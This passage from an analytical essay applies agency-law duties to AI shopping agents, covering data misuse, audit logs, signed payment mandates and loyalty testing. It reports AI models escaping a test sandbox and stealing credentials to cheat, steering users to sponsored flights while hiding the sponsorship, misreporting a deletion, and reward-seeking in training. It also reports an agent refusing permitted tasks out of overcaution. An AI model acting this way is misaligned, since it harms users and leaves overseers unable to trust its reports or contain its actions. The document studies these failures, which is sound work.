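These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it would be in an office. Gupta and colleagues counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three attempts, and they measured what the AI agent gathered for a task, which may be more than it would put in its final answer. They also found that when GPT-5.6 Sol read everything, it almost never used personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it used 35.7% of the private details attached to facts it needed, such as the reason for a colleague's absence.

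### Where the comparison with money fails

If a provider takes $300 from Ruth's account, she can see that her balance has fallen. If it copies her medical letters, she still has them and may never learn that anyone else does. Repaying the $300 makes up for most of the financial loss, but returning a copied letter does not make the recipient forget what it says. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that deleting a record from an AI agent's memory does not retract what the agent has already told someone.

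Users also often want an AI agent to mix their data. To plan a trip, it has to combine a calendar, an inbox and a travel budget, so a strict rule against mixing would make it nearly useless. Money is different, because nobody gains from having their $500 in the same account as a stranger's. Much of a user's data also belongs partly to other people, since an email from a friend may contain the friend's secrets.

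The Restatement allows for some of these differences. The duty to avoid commingling covers property. Section 8.05, which forbids misappropriation, has separate clauses for property and confidential information. The clause on information restricts what a legal agent may use or disclose, and for whose purposes. A rule about use suits data better than a rule about where it is stored. A rule about use lets the AI agent read a medical letter to book a taxi to the hospital, but forbids the provider to tell an insurer about the appointment.

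### Using what belongs to the user for something else

A provider could misuse its users' data to target advertising, train its next model or study the market. Genasci Smith and colleagues would allow these uses only with informed consent. Clause (C) of the Senate's discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act would forbid using the data for advertising, sale and other secondary commercial purposes even if the user agreed. The technical standards that connect AI agents to services do not restrict commercial use of the data that passes through them.

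Many providers would have difficulty passing agency law's test for consent. Users cannot tell from a clause that allows a company to use data "to improve our services" whether the company will train a model on their letters or sell a report on their shopping. A user also cannot consent on behalf of a friend whose secrets are in the user's inbox.

The same duty covers credentials and computing that the user pays for. Suppose a user rents a server for an AI agent, and the provider uses it overnight to test a new product. The user pays a flat fee and loses nothing, but the provider has used the user's property for its own purposes. A legal agent who did this with a principal's property would be in breach, and so would one who used it for another customer's job.

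An AI agent may also misuse a credential without any decision by the provider. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a programming agent that receives database credentials to fix a fault and could use them again in an unrelated task. Most tests would miss this because they clear the agent's memory between tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more extreme case, in which two of its models escaped a test environment, stole credentials and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Nobody had entrusted those credentials to the models, so this was closer to burglary than to a breach of trust. But it shows that a provider's promise not to misuse credentials is not enough without technical limits on the agent.

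### What a breach can cost

Section 8.05 forbids the use itself and does not mention harm. This makes sense because a principal can rarely see how a legal agent uses property or information, and would find it even harder to prove a resulting loss. If legal agents had to pay only for proven losses, they could keep the profit whenever the principal could not prove one. Cranch quoted an older version of the same idea in *Yates*, that every profit a legal agent secretly makes from the principal's property belongs to the principal.

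DeMott describes several remedies that follow from this. The principal can claim compensation for any loss, make the legal agent surrender the profit, and ask the court to take back the pay the legal agent earned while disloyal. This last remedy is easy to calculate, and it may be the only one available when the legal agent gained nothing and the principal cannot prove a loss. Courts used to treat it as automatic in some cases, but recent decisions leave it to the judge, partly because it can give the principal a windfall.

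In *Phansalkar v. Andersen Weinroth & Co.*, an adviser at a small investment bank worked on four deals in his last eighteen months and took investment opportunities for himself in three of them. The bank had not paid him deal by deal, so the court made him give up his pay for the period of disloyalty. He was also liable for the profits he had made.

The difference between these remedies could be very large for a provider. Suppose it has 200,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and for six months it secretly sells reports on their purchases to a retailer for a total of $1 million. No user pays more for anything, so ordinary compensation would probably be close to zero. If the provider had to surrender its profit, each user would get $5. If it had to give back six months of fees, each would get $120, for a total of $24 million. A judge might think that excessive, but it would discourage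 other providers from doing the same. The provider of a free AI agent has no fees to give back, although it may have the strongest motive to sell data.

A court can also impose a constructive trust, which treats a wrongdoer as holding particular property for the victim. The victim can then claim the property itself, ahead of ordinary creditors. Yates and McIntire made a similar argument, that Arden had become a trustee of the land he bought with their money. The remedy would suit the $1 million if the provider had kept it in an identifiable account.

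It suits model training much less well. A provider that trains a model on its users' letters mixes them with an enormous amount of other text, and probably cannot isolate what the model learned from them. Applied literally, the rule in *Yates* would give the users the whole model. A court is unlikely to go that far when the letters made up a tiny part of the training data, and the profit from any one user's letters would be almost impossible to calculate. Preventing this use therefore matters more than compensating users for it.

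All these remedies are available only if the provider owes fiduciary duties. Without a new statute, most users would have to rely on the provider's terms.

### Whose terms govern the data

Robinhood's terms show that a user may learn little from the company that holds the account about what happens to their data. A customer who opens an agentic trading account authorises an outside AI agent to view the account's data, including the portfolio's value and buying power. Robinhood says that data the customer shares with an AI provider "leaves Robinhood's security environment" and falls under that provider's terms. The customer assumes all risk for how the provider uses it.

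Two customers with identical Robinhood accounts could therefore have different protection for the same data if one connected ChatGPT and the other Claude. Robinhood's virtual card is more restrictive because it hides other account information from the AI agent by default. For trading, Robinhood protects the money much better than the data. The AI agent cannot spend more than the customer put in the account, but Robinhood's terms don't stop the AI provider from using what it learns there to train a model or sell advertising.

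Amazon runs both its shop and the shop's AI agent, so users do not have to work out which company's terms apply. But Genasci Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how well companies disclose the commercial use of data their AI agents collect, or whether they ask for consent.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want a federal privacy law to cover the transfer of data between companies as well as its collection. For instance, an AI agent might take income records from one bank to apply for a loan at another. A law that regulated only the first bank would miss most of the risk. They would also limit agents to the data and access each instruction requires.

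### What design can enforce against the provider

Engineers can satisfy most of the duty to keep money separate through the system's design. If the money stays in the user's own account until a shop receives it, the provider cannot mix it with other money, even if its staff are careless or dishonest. If a provider wants to hold balances, the law should require it to back them and keep records, because its own software controls the pooled money.

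A provider can also keep users apart by design, giving each one a separate memory store and separate credentials and using ordinary code to refuse any request that crosses between them. This has little downside when the users are strangers, but in an office, Gupta and colleagues found that divided AI agents missed information they needed. Filtering what the AI agent passes on caused a similar problem. The best filter they tested cut the share of wrongly used facts to about 6%, but left the AI agent with only 77.9% of the facts it needed.

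Code can enforce only simple divisions within one person's data, such as keeping the agent out of a work mailbox during a personal shopping task. Deciding whether to mention a medical appointment in an email still takes the model's judgment, because it depends on who will read the email and why.

These walls don't restrain the provider, which builds them and can usually read the data behind them. Storing an AI agent's memory on the user's device would help, but if the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider still receives whatever the model reads. Preventing the provider from reusing that data therefore requires an enforceable rule. An investigator can find contracts and invoices for data sales and advertising deals, but because training leaves no invoice, investigating it would require access to the provider's training data and to records of where it came from.

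## Whether an audit log can serve as an account

Someone who lets an AI agent spend money may later see only a line on a card statement. A legal agent has a duty to account for the money, so the principal can demand more. An AI agent's software can produce an audit log, which records as events happen what the AI agent did, with what access and on whose instruction. Such a log would be far more detailed than most human bookkeeping, but it might still lack things a court would look for.

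### What courts expect from the person who kept the books

In *Walker Land and Cattle Co. v. Daub*, the Supreme Court of Nebraska relied on a comment to section 382 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, which dates from 1958 and has since been superseded. The comment requires a legal agent to be able to state what the principal is owed. It also requires the agent to keep an accurate record of the people involved, the dates and amounts of what came in, and the payments made, and to take the receipts that are customary in business. The standard for these duties is reasonableness, given local business customs and the nature of the job.

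The case shows how much a court may tolerate. Walker Land and Cattle managed a farm for Russell and Carolyn Daub, who lived in Omaha. Each year it sent them one handwritten sheet, with their income and expenses beside those of another owner. Most expenses were round figures, split two-thirds to one-third without explanation, and the later sheets came without invoices. The Daubs did not object until April 1981, when a lender demanded $70,000 that they had guaranteed. They got a fuller report only in January 1983. Accountants had prepared it for a different dispute, and many invoices were missing.

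The manager had the burden of proof because it ran the business and controlled the accounts. It had to prove its figures to a "reasonable certainty", and the court held that the late report and the other evidence barely met that standard. But the manager lost its 1980 fee of about $4,495, partly because it had refused for so long to account.

In *Adkins v. Moody* (1957), the legal agent was a store employee who failed to keep accurate records. He was the son of the owner, Hazel Moody, and claimed to have bought the stock. The trial court appointed an auditor, who resigned because the son's files were too confused for him to audit the business. The son had the burden of proof, so the gaps in his records counted against him, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a judgment of $26,859.51 for his mother.

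The user of an AI agent would not normally benefit from this rule unless the provider owed fiduciary duties. In an ordinary contract claim, the user has to prove the breach, often with records that only the provider holds.

### One purchase, field by field

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy a suitcase for under $120 that will arrive by Friday. The agent compares four suitcases and buys one for $110. A full account of the purchase would have six entries.

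| Entry | For the suitcase | In ordinary logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's request, with its date and time | Yes, in the provider's record of the conversation |
| Permission used | A card token limited to $120 and valid for 24 hours | Partly: the shop may see only that the token was valid |
| Options seen | Four suitcases, with prices and delivery dates, in the order they appeared | Only if the provider saves its search results |
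| Payment | $110 to the shop, with the date, time and card | Yes, at the bank and the card network |
| Receipt | The item, order number, delivery date and terms for returns | Yes, at the shop and usually in the user's email |
| Benefit to the provider | A $6 commission from the shop | No: it appears in the provider's contracts and accounts |

The comment to section 382 clearly covers the payment and the receipt. The instruction and the permission show whether the AI agent stayed within its authority, and the options help show whether it chose well. The commission also belongs in the account, because a legal agent who secretly takes one generally has to hand it over. An AI agent may have no record of the commission, since the shop may pay the provider monthly under a contract that the model never reads. The provider would then have to add the $6 commission from its own books.

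The entries that do exist are scattered among several companies. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an AI agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. The shop accepted a valid token that the user may have approved weeks earlier.

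Luitel had seen a similar problem in research on data breaches, where an organisation's history was split up if its identifier changed between records. Luitel proposes that the provider sign a record naming the user's account, the AI agent and the limits of the task, so that the shop and the payment service can check it. The user would approve those limits before the AI agent starts. The AI AGENT Act would require real-time records of an AI agent's actions but, as Luitel points out, would not expressly require companies to link those records.

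### How signed mandates work

In September 2025, Google announced a partial solution, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for recording what a user has authorised an AI agent to buy. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the login standards body, in April 2026. A FIDO group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as a starting point for the alliance's own specifications, so the details may change.

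The current version, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out, uses two signed mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the AI agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how much it may pay and by what means, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. If the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

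1. The AI agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of its contents and price.
2. The AI agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls without using a language model.
3. The user reads the mandates and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them with the user's key.
4. The AI agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
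5. The AI agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks the mandate against the basket, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket.
6. The shop signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment.

A user who will be away signs "open" mandates at step 3, which set limits such as acceptable products, permitted shops and a maximum price. They also contain a public key that matches the AI agent's secret key, so a thief who copied the mandates could not use them. When the AI agent finds a suitable basket, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. The companies check these against the user's limits and refuse any purchase outside those limits. A shop that is unsure what the user wanted can require the user to come back and confirm.

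The payment mandate contains a hash of the shop's signed basket. A hash is a short code computed from a document's contents, and any change to the document produces a different code. If the shop later changed the price from $110 to $140, the basket would no longer match the hash in the mandate. For shops that use the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard, its *AP2 Mandates* requires the checkout mandate to include the shop's signature.

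### What a mandate could prove in a dispute

If the user says the suitcase should have cost $90, whoever settles the dispute can recompute the hashes, check the signatures and match the receipts to the mandates. The shop can then show that the user approved $110 or a limit that allowed it. If the shop overcharged, the user can prove it just as easily. In Luitel's example, the user had never signed a mandate, so a shop that required one would have refused to sell the shirt, but a shop that accepted an ordinary token would still have sold it.

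Wagman points out that a signature cannot prove that the AI agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. AP2 has fields for the shop, the items, the amount, the payment method and the dates, but none for the suitcases the AI agent rejected, the provider's commission or the user's original words. The record of an approval in ChatGPT Wallet would not settle these questions either.

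The missing words matter because the AI agent drafts the mandate. Suppose the user asked for a bag that fits in an aircraft cabin, and the AI agent listed three that are slightly too big. A user who approves the list without checking the measurements has signed for the wrong bag, and the shop can use the mandate as evidence of that approval. In version 0.2, items are limited to a list of particular products, so a request for "a quiet hotel near the beach" has to become a list before the user leaves. Developers can define other kinds of limit, but someone still has to translate the request into those limits.

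AP2's designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in the system as a potential attacker and rely on the signed limits to cap the cost of a bad choice.

A signed mandate's value as evidence also depends on whose key signs it. In one arrangement, an outside company that the shop trusts issues the user a digital credential for signing mandates. In the other, the AI agent's provider obtains the user's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. That may satisfy a shop that trusts the provider, but if the user's dispute is with the provider, the signature proves only that the provider's system recorded a consent, which is little better than an ordinary log.

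Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which the FIDO Alliance is also using, lets banks and shops check an approval without relying on a company's private logs, according to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer. Kaushik says it links the user to a key that is often secured on the user's device.

Card companies are still working out how to share such evidence. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that it would let shops, banks and networks see what a customer authorised, which they do not routinely share today. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the FIDO Alliance's chief executive said the question of who is behind an AI agent's transaction, and how anyone would confirm it,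 was still unresolved.

### A record of acts and a report of reasons

A bank's record of a transfer comes from the software that made it, but when a user asks an AI agent what it did, the model writes new text, which can be wrong. Cheong and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which a researcher asked an AI agent to delete certain names from its memory. The agent replied that it had, and later told another user that the record was gone. It had removed the names from a permanent file, but they remained in the text of the session, which the model was still reading. The agent did not distinguish between the two places, so it could not report accurately on what it still held. Cheong and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate deception.

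An ordinary log would have correctly recorded that the AI agent had edited a file, but a user could easily have taken this to mean that the names were completely deleted. A useful entry would add that the names were still in the current session, which ordinary software could check by searching the session for them. In the same tests, another AI agent, under pressure to delete an email, found that its mail program had no delete command. A list of the commands available to an AI agent is better evidence of what it could have done than its own assurance.

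Reports of reasons are harder to check. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a provider could save this text in the log. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which models saw sample questions before answering a new one. The position of the correct answer in the samples influenced their choices, but the models' explanations were plausible and never mentioned it. Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning should not count as a way of seeing inside a model, since a model can rely on a shortcut and still write a coherent argument that omits it.

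An AI agent might therefore choose a suitcase because it came first in the list, then write a paragraph about its excellent reviews. The paragraph is worth keeping, since it may contain an obvious error such as the wrong delivery date. But a court should treat it as a claim about the choice and look for better evidence, such as the list of options. If the list includes an identical suitcase for $85, the user can see that something went wrong, whatever the model wrote. Human legal agents also give convenient explanations for what they did, and in *Walker* the court worked mainly from sales, payments and invoices.

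### Telling the user what a job will cost

A principal would also want to know the likely cost of a job before it starts. Many providers charge for each token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt each of 500 programming tasks four times. One attempt at a task could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another, though a model's most expensive attempt typically used about twice as many as its cheapest.

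The extra spending often did not improve results. In the more expensive attempts, the AI agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files, and their success rate levelled off. They also tended to use more tokens on tasks that every model failed, and a user would still have to pay for those tokens. When the researchers asked the models to predict their own token use, they consistently predicted too little. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together.

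These were programming tasks, and newer models have since appeared, so the figures may not apply to someone buying a suitcase. But a provider can inform its users without a good forecast, because its software can keep an exact count of tokens as the AI agent uses them. It can offer a warning and a spending cap, just as a builder who can't say what a repair will cost can agree to phone at $300 and stop at $500. Bai and colleagues think that even rough predictions could support early alerts. A provider that charges by the token has some reason not to offer them, because it earns more when its AI agent repeats steps without making progress.

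### Who holds the log and who can change it

The provider usually holds the fullest record, but the user may want to question the provider's own conduct. The courts in *Walker* and *Adkins* dealt with the same problem by putting the burden of proof on whoever kept the books. Engineers can add some protection before any dispute arises by including in each log entry a hash of the one before it, so that changing an entry breaks its link to everything after it. A provider could still recalculate the whole chain, so the user or an independent company should hold a recent hash.

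This method can reveal a changed entry but not an event that the provider never recorded. To find missing events, someone has to compare the log with the bank's and the shop's records. AP2's list of those who may be able to supply mandates and receipts in a dispute includes the shop, the card network and the payment processor, but not the user. Sending the user a copy of every mandate and receipt at the time of purchase would be a simple improvement.

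The AI agent should not be able to edit the log. AP2 requires software to protect receipts from the model that does the shopping. Otherwise, a model compromised by prompt injection could alter the receipt for a successful purchase to show a refusal, then use the same permission to buy the item again.

### How long to keep it, and what to delete

AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep a mandate. A permission to spend should expire within hours or days, but the evidence of it should be kept for years. The Daubs first objected to the 1978 figures in 1981, and Hazel Moody's claim went back seven years. The list of options should stay with the payment record, since a user may take a long time to notice that an AI agent favours one shop. A list of four products and their prices takes up little space. The provider could delete the full web pages much sooner, unless the user has complained.

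A complete log also threatens privacy. A year of purchases can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a debt. AP2 limits this by giving the shop the basket and the card network the amount, while the hash lets someone match the two in a dispute. A user who approved five shops only has to reveal the one that made the sale. The maximum price is harder to hide, because whoever checks the payment has to see it. AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a shop that processes its own payments could learn that the user would have paid $120 for the $110 suitcase.

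Users may want to delete such records, but deletion does not always work. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested the memories of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented people with unusual personal details, told each AI agent about them in conversation, and later asked questions to find what it had stored. The memory that users could view contained about 20% less, on average, than the agents had stored. When the researchers deleted everything, all five agents still revealed some details, though far fewer than before. A user could therefore lose the visible record, and with it the evidence for a claim, while the provider kept some of the information.

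If a user deletes the record of a purchase and later complains about the purchase, it would be unfair to make the provider prove what happened. AP2 suggests a compromise. Part of an AP2 mandate consists of hashes, with the readable details stored alongside. A random value mixed into each hash stops anyone from guessing the details. A provider could delete its readable copy and keep the hash, while the user kept their own copy. In a dispute, the user could produce that copy and the hash would prove it genuine. If the user lost the copy, that evidence would be gone, though the bank and the shop would still have their own records of the sale.

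### Where the duty to inform begins

For a purchase, an AI agent that kept a log linking the six entries would satisfy the duty to account better than most human legal agents do. The log would have exact times and amounts, and a receipt for every payment. The provider would have to add its commission to the log, and an outsider would need a way to check that figure against the provider's accounts.

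The duty to inform is harder to satisfy, because a log can contain a fact that never reaches the user. Suppose an AI agent books a ferry for Friday and later reads an email saying that the ferry is cancelled. The log will record the email, but the user may still turn up at the harbour. A provider can program alerts for predictable events, such as a cancellation, a failed payment or a price rise. But it takes the model's judgment to decide whether a less obvious fact, such as building work next to the hotel, matters to this user.

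A long log can weaken a user's position. In *Walker*, the court noted that the Daubs had not objected for years, although the expenses were obviously rounded, and it let the manager keep its fees for 1978 and 1979. A provider could argue that a user who received a 4,000-line log every month and never complained had accepted everything in it. A court should give that argument little weight if a $6 commission was on line 2,716. A provider that wants to rely on the user's silence should put the commission at the top of a summary that the user can read in a minute.

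## Whether loyalty can be trained and tested

Riedl and Desai use an example to show that an AI agent can do what its user asked and still be disloyal. A user asks the agent to buy an item for less than $500. One shop sells it for $425 and another for $450, and the agent buys it for $450 because its provider has a deal with that shop. A payment token capped at $500 would allow the purchase, and an audit log would correctly record the request, the payment and the receipt. But a human legal agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

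An AI agent could make the same purchase even if its provider had no deal with the shop. The provider might have told it to find the lowest price, and the model might have failed because the $450 shop had a more persuasive web page. Better training can reduce failures like that, but it helps much less when the provider has written the system prompt to make the agent favour a partner.

### What models did when airlines were sponsors

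The steering that Owens and Law described comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt included a suggestion to prioritise flights from certain sponsoring airlines. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight with no sponsor or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They picked the sponsors at random each time, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results.

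Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In another experiment, the customer asked to book with a named airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative, often without mentioning the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when it raised a sponsored alternative |
|---|---|---|
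| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | about 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus steered customers least in the first experiment but almost never disclosed a sponsorship in the second. Checking only which flight the model recommended would have missed this. So would checking for lies, because the researchers found no false statements about the flights in the second experiment.

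The models treated customers who seemed well off worse, recommending the sponsored flight to them 64.1% of the time on average, compared with 48.6% for customers who seemed poor. A human adviser owes rich and poor clients the same duty of loyalty, even if the adviser thinks a rich client will hardly notice the extra cost.

Wu and colleagues also varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

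log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The parameter α measures the model's general readiness to recommend the sponsor, while β and γ measure the weight it gives to the customer's money and the company's commission. Most models had a moderate or high α. They also responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the size of the commission, though some recommended the sponsor so often that a bigger commission could make little difference. Apparently, the provider only had to ask the model to favor the sponsor, without offering a strong business reason.

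The researchers also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsor less, but often did not stop completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. That is a failure to follow instructions, and an honest provider would want to fix it. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave. A tester could repeat the experiment on any model.

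### Biases that nobody paid for

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that the sponsored-recommendation effect disappeared in every model when the user added a request of about thirty tokens, except when the sponsored products were harmful. This defence helps users who know about it, but agency law does not require clients to ask their advisers to be loyal. A provider could add the request to every task automatically, but one that profits from steering would have no reason to.

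An AI agent can also favour a shop or brand that has no deal with its provider. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A competitor could overcome this with a rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star. Authoritative-sounding marketing language, including invented clinical evidence, also worked, and had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 points on the rating.

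These models were not serving a sponsor, so calling them disloyal would be misleading. The invented evidence is better treated as a failure of care, because a competent buyer should check such claims. But the user pays too much either way, and brand bias makes disloyalty harder to detect. If an AI agent keeps choosing a famous brand that also pays its provider, the payments may or may not be the reason.

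The user is unlikely to see the difference. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that shoppers can scroll past a sponsored search result or install an ad blocker, but in a conversation the same model answers the question, selects the products and describes them.

### Turning legal duties into test cases

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) tries to test for several legal duties directly. The project, which Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned, gives an AI agent two documents. One is a contract that lists the provider's duties, such as loyalty, care and obedience. The other sets out what the user has authorised, including spending limits, approved sellers and preferences. The agent then works through 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and seven involving businesses.

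Seven code checks cover narrow questions, such as whether the agent let the user confirm a purchase or whether a seller's payment influenced its choice. A language model then judges whether the whole response met the expected standard. In April 2026, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, passed this judgment in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. It offered the required chance to confirm in all 47.

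It also passed every conflict-of-interest test, but there were only three. An AI agent that took a seller's side in 30% of such cases would still pass all three about a third of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of cases, a tester would need to see it pass about 300 scenarios in a row.

Greenwood highlights one failure that has little to do with conflicts. The AI agent sometimes refused tasks within its authority because it was too cautious about exceeding that authority. A test that counted only disloyal purchases would give a good score to an agent that bought nothing.

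Greenwood acknowledges that the scenarios are a curated set, that nobody has measured how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs, and that GPT-4o-mini stood in for a real product. The tests also begin with a system prompt instructing the model to be loyal, so they can show whether a model obeys a provider that wants loyalty. That is valuable, but a different provider could use the same model with a different system prompt.

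These tests also use a looser definition of loyalty than agency law does. Greenwood's version of the duty is "no recommendation influenced by vendor compensation without disclosure", so an AI agent could let a payment influence its choice as long as it said so. Section 8.06 of the Restatement requires both disclosure and the principal's consent.

### What the developers' own rules would allow

A developer's written rules matter here because it trains its models to follow them. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec ranked a business's instructions above the user's, so a model following it could obey the system prompt "prefer our partner's shop" and buy there for $450. The purchase would also satisfy the user's request, because the user asked only for something under $500.

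Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the user somewhat more protection. A business can limit what Claude does for users, but it should not turn Claude against their basic interests, and Claude should not deceive users in ways that harm them. These rules might prohibit a secret $25 overpayment. But the business could argue that it had a legitimate reason to favour its partner, that the user stayed within budget and that nobody said anything untrue. A model could reasonably read the constitution either way.

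Under a duty of undivided loyalty, an instruction to favour a partner would have no effect on an AI agent that a company offers to shoppers as their own agent, unless the shopper had given informed consent under section 8.06. The provider's system prompt cannot supply that consent, just as an estate agent cannot consent on a buyer's behalf to a commission from the seller.

Neither company has adopted undivided loyalty as a general rule, and with good reason, since many businesses use the same models to represent themselves. A better rule would depend on whom the AI agent claims to represent. An agent that openly works for a shop can favour the shop's goods, but if the provider tells users that the agent works for them, the model should treat a hidden preference for a partner as invalid.

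A model could learn that distinction, but its input may not include the facts needed to apply it, such as how the provider advertises the product or whether the user clicked "agree" on a clear explanation of the commission. The provider could attach a signed record of the user's consent to each task, much like a payment mandate. That record would be better evidence than a statement in the system prompt that all users have agreed.

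### How a developer could train for loyalty

A developer that has chosen a rule could train for it much as it trains for helpfulness. One training example might show a user asking for an item under $500, a system prompt that favours a partner, and an AI agent that buys one for $425 and mentions the partner's offer.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The AI agent attempts many purchases in simulated shops, and a grader, which may be another model or ordinary code, scores the results. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Because the developer knows every price in a simulated shop, code can deduct any amount the AI agent overpaid for identical goods from its score. Hotel bookings are harder to score because guests want different things.

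Some evidence suggests that broad training of this kind works. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits into a larger training run, using situations that put those traits under pressure or set them against competing incentives. The model became more truthful, transparent and open to correction, and it improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of deception. The training did not target loyalty to one user, which can conflict with concern for other people, but the results make it plausible that a developer could train loyalty that carries over to situations outside the training data.

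Training can also spread habits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. The simplest form of the equation sets the change in a trait's frequency equal to the trait's covariance with reward, divided by the average reward.

In a made-up example, a developer rewards an AI agent for completing purchases. In 100 attempts, the agent uses a partner's shop 40 times and other shops 60 times. The partner has a simpler checkout, so 90% of purchases there succeed, compared with 60% elsewhere. That gives 36 successful purchases from the partner and 36 from the other shops. If the next round of behaviour simply copied the successes, the partner's share would rise from 40% to 50%, even though nobody rewarded the agent for favouring the partner. The equation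 gives the same 10-point increase, since a covariance of 0.072 divided by an average reward of 0.72 is 0.10.

In experiments on small models, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that the equation tracked such changes very closely. A trait that was absent at the start could not spread, however well it would have scored. Developers therefore have a reason to check for favouritism before reinforcement learning begins and to look for rewards that happen to correlate with it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a broader framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. With such measurements, a developer could change the reward that causes a bad habit instead of trying to suppress it later.

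### A model that learns to please its grader

An AI agent might learn to buy at $425 because that is good for the user, or because it expects a grader to check the price. Agents with either motive would get the same score throughout training, but they could behave very differently in a live shop where nobody is checking.

Researchers call the tendency to act on beliefs about what a grader rewards "reward-seeking". Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. An AI agent that hid a cheaper offer from its grader would be reward-hacking. An agent that chose the cheaper offer only because it expected to be checked would be reward-seeking, even though it did what its designers wanted.

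Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model cares about what its developer wants or what its grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. A model that cares what its developer wants should become more honest after training on the first set, while one that cares about the grader should become more honest after training on the second.

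The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

The researchers then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor something and could finish a programming task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

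For loyalty, the 9% is as worrying as the 87%, because a tester who saw only the honest version might have concluded that the model kept its promises, when it was mostly doing what it thought the grader wanted. An AI agent with this habit could treat a user well in every test, then favour a partner if it came to believe that its provider scored it on commissions.

The result has important limits because the tests involved programming and o3 was trained further before its release. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after similar reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking therefore seems to depend on the model and how its developer trains it.

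Varied training may contribute to reward-seeking. In a simple mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards helps with every task, while a habit such as comparing three shops helps only with shopping. This complicates training for loyalty, because varied examples are also the usual way to make good behaviour carry over to new situations.

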